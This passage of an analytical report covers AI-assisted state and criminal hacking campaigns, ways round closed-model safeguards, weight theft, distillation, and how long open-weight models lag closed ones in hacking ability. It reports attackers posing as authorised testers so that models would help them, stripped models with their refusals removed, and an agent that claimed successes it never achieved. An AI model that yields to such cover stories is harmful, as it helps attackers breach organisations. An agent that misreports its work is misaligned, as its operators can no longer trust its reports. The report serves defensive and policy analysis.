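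So the widest part of the attack needed no AI. As with the ShinyHunters affiliates, the agents probably helped more once the attackers were inside. Microsoft reported that in several cases the group went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access in less than three hours. Most of the group's attempts failed, and Microsoft didn't say how many customers the group had compromised. The group evidently planned to stay in some places, because it planted new credentials that would not expire until 2028.

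### How much did the agents add?

Google's researchers, who had investigated ARTEX attacks since late August, were less impressed. Rohit Nambiar, who co-wrote their report, told iTnews that the frameworks were real but called the activity it described a "warning shot" from "unsophisticated skids", slang for low-skilled attackers who rely on other people's tools. He wasn't describing Vapor Panda. He also said Google had no evidence of hacking without any human involvement, which fits the transcripts from Vapor Panda's operator. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, added that attackers still relied on stolen credentials and unpatched systems.

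Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) supports part of this view. It names six groups that use ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing, five of them linked to the Chinese or North Korean state. One is Salt Typhoon, which American agencies believe broke into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024, according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft*. This was well before anyone had published ARTEX. A service with hackers that skilled doesn't need an agent to break into a difficult target.

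A state actor may need agents to attack many targets at once. Meyers said Vapor Panda was already sophisticated and gained the ability to target hundreds of organisations simultaneously. Even a large intelligence service has more possible targets than skilled people, so it has to leave some targets alone. If an agent makes a small ministry or a minor supplier worth an operator's afternoon, organisations once spared because they were unimportant will lose that protection. Nambiar's remark about skill is therefore compatible with Meyers's about scale.

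Kaspersky described a smaller campaign in which Chinese-speaking attackers, whom it didn't link to any known group, broke into educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. In one case they got in by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they installed an agent, it mapped the network in about five hours, and they controlled the administrators' accounts within three to four days.

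### Why Chinese groups choose DeepSeek

If Chinese groups have access to the same tools as everyone else, their choice of model may show whether safeguards on closed models matter to them. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, has obtained scripts and logs from hackers affiliated with the Chinese government. In a syndicated report carried by NDTV, the firm's researchers say these hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is capable, customisable, cheap to run and has weak protections against use in hacking. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said Western models were "highly sought-after" but that their stricter guardrails took much more effort to bypass.

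This is the best public evidence that refusals and monitoring on closed models change what state-linked groups do, but price, access and secrecy could also explain it. TeamT5 has recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model, and the researchers think it costs too much for hackers to run. Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled companies from its services, so a group needs a false identity or a reseller just to get access. State-linked groups also have good reason not to send their plans to an American company, even if its model would do everything they asked. In addition, TeamT5 can't always tell which model an attacker used.

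None of these fully explains why the same hackers still want Western models. If secrecy or price settled the matter, they would have no reason to work at getting past the guardrails. They seem to regard the closed models as better and the safeguards as an obstacle, which some groups overcome. Slime22, for example, broke into a Taiwanese technology company, then posed as an engineer running security tests to get Claude Code to help it move between the company's computers. GTG-1002 had also succeeded with a false claim of authorisation a year earlier.

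Price can't be the full explanation either, since state-linked groups pay far more for other tools. The security company CyCraft found thousands of screenshots from a Chinese firm of about ten people that sold hacking software to at least four groups. One customer's activity overlapped with that of Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. The firm charged 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, or about $44,500 to $74,000. At $25 each, $44,500 would cover the planning input to almost 1,800 intrusions like the one CrowdStrike measured. The firm also used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, for help with a program to decrypt an employee's stolen messages.

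DeepSeek's lax safeguards may also be less universal than Li's account suggests. The lone operator in Taiwan whom Acronis investigated got refusals from Chinese open-weight models and had to use versions with their safeguards removed. Perhaps he phrased his requests badly or used different models. Either way, such refusals would hardly delay a state.

TeamT5 also says that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine tasks to AI. The timing suggests that AI may have contributed, but the groups might have stepped up their attacks for political reasons, and TeamT5 can count only the attacks it detects.

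The ARTEX framework can switch to another provider or key by itself when one provider's usage limit runs out, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* (2026), which summarises Microsoft's analysis. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that no single provider's safeguards limit such an operation and no single company's records show all of it. A group can therefore send harmless-looking work to a closed model and the rest to DeepSeek, much as the developers of EvilTokens did.

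### Stealing the weights

A state that wants to use the best closed model without the provider monitoring it could try to steal the model's weights. RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each of its five categories of attacker. A company at SL3 should be able to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 most standard operations by the leading cyber powers. SL5 is meant to stop the operations those powers consider most important. RAND expected SL5 to need much more investment over several years and help from national security agencies.

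Developers have claimed less than that. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls aimed chiefly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its policy at the time excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company with new methods. That is roughly RAND's third security level (SL3), which a determined intelligence service should be able to beat. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended protection between SL2 and SL4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities were. Outsiders can't check how well a company has carried out such a recommendation.

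A model's size offers some protection, because a thief has to move the file without anyone noticing. Developers don't publish the sizes of their closed models, but DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash is 552 gigabytes. If a company limits the traffic leaving the machines that hold its weights to 10 megabits a second, a file of that size takes about five days to copy (552 × 8 × 10⁹ bits ÷ 10⁷ bits a second ≈ 442,000 seconds). At 1 megabit a second, it takes about seven weeks. This gives defenders time to notice, unless the thief gets round the limit by copying the file onto a disk or recruiting an employee. Without a limit, size is little obstacle, since GTG-20006 moved hundreds of gigabytes.

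States have a clear motive to steal model weights. Meyers said in a CrowdStrike press release (2026) that China uses cyber espionage as industrial policy to try to close the gap in AI. CrowdStrike sells protection against weight theft. A motive doesn't prove that anyone has stolen a leading model's weights, and none of the campaigns above is known to have involved such a theft.

Anyone who stole the weights would escape the server-side safeguards and face only the trained refusals, which they could remove as they would from an open-weight model. Even if removing them cost a thousand times as much as it did for Llama 2-Chat, the total would be under $200,000, or less than 2 per cent of RAND's OC4 budget. If the developer had filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, the stolen model would still lack that knowledge, though a state could have its own scientists supply it.

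The provider also can't close the thief's account or block a jailbreak, and it might never learn of the theft. But a stolen model doesn't improve, so a state that wants to keep up has to steal its successor as well. If a developer reached SL4, a state would have to use one of the few OC5 operations it can run each year to steal the weights, while a cover story or a stolen key might get it most of the same help through an ordinary account.

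### What only ordinary defence can do

Safeguards on closed models have so far helped against states in two ways. They exposed GTG-20006, which chose to work where a provider could see it, and they seem to push some Chinese groups towards models those groups consider second best. How much this protects a target depends on its other defences. Denying a state the best model could greatly help protect a network like the AI Security Institute's hardened one, which only the newest models could take over. It did not help a Greek government body whose keys had apparently not changed since 2022.

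| Way in | What a model provider could do | What ordinary defence can do |
|---|---|---|
| Old authentication keys (Vapor Panda) | Nothing, if the group runs the model itself | Replace keys after any suspected leak |
| Password guessing (Storm-0940) | Block the requests, though a simple script can also guess passwords | Lock accounts after repeated failures, which stopped almost 98 per cent of this activity |
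| Credentials stolen from a supplier (Storm-0940) | Little, since a script can use them | Limit suppliers' permissions and raise an alarm when an application makes itself an administrator |
| Malware that agents keep rebuilding (GTG-20006) | Refuse the work or close the accounts | Watch what programs do as well as what they look like |

After the Vapor Panda campaign, CrowdStrike advised defenders to replace keys, including those in old backups and exports, restrict permissions, update equipment that faces the internet and monitor every server (The National Law Review, 2026). This advice is mostly conventional, and none of it mentions the attackers' model. Defenders have to do some of this quickly. Among flaws with public attack code, 88 per cent of the exploitation that CrowdStrike (2026) saw in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release, and two China-linked groups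 moved within 24 hours. A company that installs updates once a month will be too late for most of these attacks, whether or not the attackers use an agent.

Agents also give defenders an advantage for now because they are noisy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in November that attack frameworks "trade stealth for speed" (Help Net Security, *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework*, 2026). The frameworks send bursts of varied requests and touch almost everything they find. Blocking known addresses or software signatures works less well because operators change them often. By late November, the security company Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants of ARTEX (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, 2026).

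Microsoft also recommends traps. Defenders can plant decoy systems and false passwords, slow their replies, or show an agent fake evidence that it has succeeded so that it stops. According to @IT, these methods reduced attack traffic and gave reliable alarms. They exploit a weakness that also troubled GTG-1002, whose agent claimed successes it hadn't had. A better model would presumably be harder to fool.

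Agent-run attacks may not stay noisy either. The National Cyber Security Centre expects that someone could build a framework designed for stealth, and GTG-20006 had already automated part of this work by having agents check whether security products could detect its malware. Spies have more reason than extortionists to avoid detection because they have more to lose from exposure.

Meyers told Korean reporters that organisations can still detect and resist these attacks if they can see what is happening on their systems and monitor them around the clock. He sells that service, but the speed of reported attacks supports his case for constant monitoring. Storm-0940 sometimes gained privileged access in less than three hours. In another case Microsoft reported, an agent went from searching public code for credentials to taking data from a victim's cloud in five minutes. If nobody is on duty overnight,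 an attack that begins at midnight can be over before staff arrive.

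## How long does keeping weights closed delay each adversary?

Any adversary that can't steal a closed model's weights, including a state, can wait until an open-weight model matches it. That wait is the open-closed lag. During the lag, the adversary has to get past a provider's safeguards to use the closed model's capabilities. Afterwards, it can run a similar model without a provider.

### What the lag measures

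*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the clearest definition of the lag between open and closed models. The lag is the time between an open model's release and the first date a closed model scored at least as high on the same index. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag describes how old the open model's abilities are, but it doesn't predict when an open model will reach 60.

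AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the most careful measurement of this delay for hacking. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released 4 months before it. AISI also gave each model ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost 7 months older.

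On Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests, open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with an earlier figure of three. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. The American standards agency NIST estimated about four months for the same model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The widest range, 5 to 13 months, comes from a Positive Technologies and ITMO study, as reported in Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*.

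| Who measured | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2, at least 7 for V4 Pro |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |
| NIST, 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months for GLM-5.3 |
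| Positive Technologies and ITMO, December 2026 | Hacking | 5 to 13 months |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread comes from task length. Open models catch up sooner on short exercises than on long attacks, where one bad decision can waste all the earlier work. AISI trusts its network results less than its short-task results because it has fewer networks, and it can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or for lack of planning.

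The gap between open and closed models is widest on the hardest tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in July 2026, was the best open-weight model at hacking at the time. The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 flaws in Chrome's code engine into working attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, puts Kimi K3's overall score at 32 per cent and reports that it never reached the most severe outcome, running code of its choice, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

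Testing conditions can greatly change how a model ranks. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared 19 open and 7 closed models on a defensive security benchmark that limits how many turns an agent may take. When the researchers relaxed the limit, the two highest scores went to open models, because some of them had been running out of turns. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the consultancy Booz Allen ranked Claude Sonnet 5 15th of 18 models, but that the model rivalled Mythos when given an attack harness. That is a much bigger effect than Liu and Han found between coding harnesses. Booz Allen hadn't tested open-weight models with an attack harness, so measurements made with a plain harness may overstate how long open models lag behind closed ones.

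Refusals can distort the comparison in the other direction. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a test of finding and repairing software bugs, counts a refusal as a failure. In November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 73.7 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 41.1 per cent. Astra is surely the better hacker, but its score may accurately reflect what a customer without special approval gets from it, in which case the lag on this kind of work is already zero for that customer.

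Memorized code can inflate open models' test results too. The security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source programs. Code that the model recalled from training contributed to about 80 per cent of its successful runs, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. The model would not have this advantage with a company's private software.

A November 2026 experiment by Vals, first reported by Wired, measured a gap in ability rather than a delay in time. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes the test, which used two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, completed about 81 per cent of the objectives and a DeepSeek model 73 per cent. On the harder network, where the agent had to break into one company to reach another, they scored 27 and 21 out of 31. An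 attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with OpenAI's. Two networks are too few to settle much, but the results match AISI's finding that the gap is small on ordinary break-ins and grows with the length of the attack chain.

A reasonable estimate is that keeping weights closed delays hacking by 4 to 7 months, and longer for the most difficult work, but that delay may change. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open and closed models through most of 2025. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI warns that this doesn't show whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

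### One ability, from restricted release to stripped copy

One of those jumps came from Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at turning software flaws into working attacks. The table tracks that ability through 2026.

| Date | What happened | Who could use the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it to selected organisations | Those organisations |
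| July | Moonshot launched Kimi K3, whose weights followed | Nobody new, since it was far behind on writing attacks |
| August | Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, after two extra weeks of safety testing | Anyone able to rent the hardware |
| About a month later | A company sold access to a stripped GLM-5.3 | Anyone able to pay |

The claim that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview rests on a test by Anthropic, in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, two equally able models would differ by at least that much about half the time. By this measure, the delay was a little over four months for a technically competent attacker and a little over five for a casual one.

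Other evidence suggests the match was incomplete. Epoch's lag of 6 to 7 months, counted back from August, puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, whereas GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 12 of 12 in similar but not identical tests. GLM-5.3 may have caught up at writing single attacks but not at combining them.

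The last step, removing the refusals, made little difference to skilled users. Irregular's testers met no refusals. In Anthropic's tests, the model refused openly harmful requests but complied with 64 per cent of them when they came with a misleading cover story.

The pace between July and August also shows that defenders may get little warning. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the closed frontier. TechInformed reports that the model finished AISI's 32-step network in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3 also solved none of the hardest set of problems in Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Any reassurance from these results lasted only about a month, until GLM-5.3.

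### Who actually has to wait

A casual user also has to wait for somebody to remove the model's safeguards and host it. AISI's figures give a total delay of 5 to 8 months, shorter than the 6 to 14 months that Positive Technologies' range implied. He faces this full delay unless he finds a way past the provider's safeguards himself.

Keeping weights closed mostly doesn't delay criminal groups, because such groups have already used cover stories and stolen keys to access the ordinary Claude and GPT models. It delays them only for abilities behind heavier safeguards or a restricted release, as it did for Mythos. GTG-50020, which failed to reach an unreleased Claude model, would have had to use weaker tools until August.

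The published lag is an upper limit on the delay for a state, since no state has to wait longer than everybody else. The delay may be shorter because developers have a model before they release it, and a Chinese intelligence service could probably get one early from a Chinese company. It could also steal the weights.

### Learning from the closed model's answers

Distillation is one way to shorten the lag. A developer sends many requests to a strong model (the teacher) and trains a weaker model (the student) on the replies, adjusting the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the words the teacher wrote. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The teacher's step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable because the student learns how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

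Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of covertly training models on Claude's outputs, using accounts opened with false identities or stolen cards. In its September 2026 report, it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the largest such campaign it had measured. The operators collected the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic says they used it to train Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another pool.

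At its peak the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A busy coding agent can make hundreds of calls in one turn, so volume alone would hardly have exposed these accounts. Anthropic attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same three months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Anthropic has high confidence in its attributions, but it competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check the evidence.

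Nobody has published an estimate of how many months distillation saves. Anthropic says it found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It says it also found that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges hardly mention those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's refusals or the provider's classifiers.

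Server-side safeguards can slow distillation, though. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) tried to distill hacking skill from Fable but gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. So the delay depends partly on the safeguards of the least protected strong closed model.

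Restricted release blocks this route because other developers can't get the model's answers to copy. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos. But GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's test within about four months, so restricting release doesn't stop rivals from building similar models.

### Developers who now hold back

Until recently, the lag depended on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. In November 2026, the journalists Ding and Anderson reported that several had become more cautious. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced Hy4's hacking abilities before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In August, Z.ai had instead warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3.

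These decisions followed an October proposal by China's Ministry of Commerce to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Language models that officials judge "world-leading" could also face limits on deployment abroad. Charles Li of TeamT5 thinks Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset. If so, the ban would delay foreign criminals and foreign states but not China's own services, which would keep access to whatever the companies held back.

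According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, DeepSeek may stop open-weight release of a model at or beyond the frontier in a risk area unless its analysis ends with an internally documented safety margin. The four risk areas are cybercrime, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. DeepSeek sets the margin and decides whether a model meets it, and says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. There isn't much of a record to judge it by, since a SemiAnalysis study cited by Actualno found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, or about 31 models.

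Reducing a model's hacking ability is less reliable than withholding its weights because an attacker can try to train the ability back in, as they can with a model trained on filtered data. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, said reducing the ability strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but is not perfect.

Keeping weights closed does not affect models whose weights are already public, and the delay ends for everyone once any developer releases the weights of a better model. Withholding weights can lengthen the wait for the next ability if all the leading developers do it, so a government rule could matter more than any one company's policy.

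### The argument over open weights

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 asking policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. According to CBS News, they accepted that the risks are "real and distinct", but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that openness lets more people find and fix flaws. Anthropic didn't sign, and its head, Dario Amodei, answered days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as to make them easier.

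Some evidence supports the letter's argument about defenders. Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate a break-in at the company. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* reports that a security company, Tenzai, used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in live networks. But the signatories have commercial reasons to want open models, just as Anthropic has reasons not to. A provider can also give defenders access through a vetted programme.

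Nathan Lambert, a researcher and newsletter writer, wrote in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold and that, more than a month later, there was little public sign of harm. A rush of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on 30 October, he largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" undersells the turbulence for anyone who hadn't expected any, and that some safety researchers had described the new instability reasonably.

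His main reason for staying calm is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page, but this requirement offers little reassurance because criminals have been doing that for decades.

A month or two is also a short time to look for harm, and the October disclosures support both sides. Many were flaws that defenders found and reported, which is what advocates of openness want to see. Vapor Panda's campaign, run mostly on DeepSeek, took place the same month, but its best-documented intrusion relied on old keys.

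### What defenders do with the time

AISI calls the lag a preparation time, during which defenders with the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic tried to use this time through Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to 13 large American companies in April. According to a summary reproduced by Mediafax, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* compared these companies with 267 Chinese technology firms, which had no access. The 13 companies each disclosed about 36 more flaws per month, on a base of 29.

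Over the four months before GLM-5.3, that would be about 1,900 extra flaws (13 × 36 × 4). But Anthropic chose the companies, and Chinese firms are a poor comparison. Compared with 26 large firms from elsewhere, the gain was only about 40 per cent, which brings the total nearer 600. Either total is substantial for four months. Anthropic's selection also left out most organisations, including every bank but one.

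Disclosing a flaw protects customers only after the maker repairs it and they install the repair. Suppose a team finds a flaw in the second month, the maker takes another month to fix it, and a customer updates once a month. That customer may not be safe until the end of the fourth month, when an open model could be arriving. The repair also shows attackers where the flaw was.

OpenAI has responded by giving more defenders better models. It reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber, its model for vetted security teams, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into attacks, which helps a team decide what to repair first. In November it began offering a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers. Such access lengthens the head start only for teams with enough staff to act on what the model finds.

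The former employer of the man with the grudge is unlikely to be in any such programme. It benefits from the delay if the maker of its mail server uses those months to find and fix flaws and someone at the company installs the updates. The delay doesn't help if the server still accepts a password that leaked in 2022, because he can log in without a better model.
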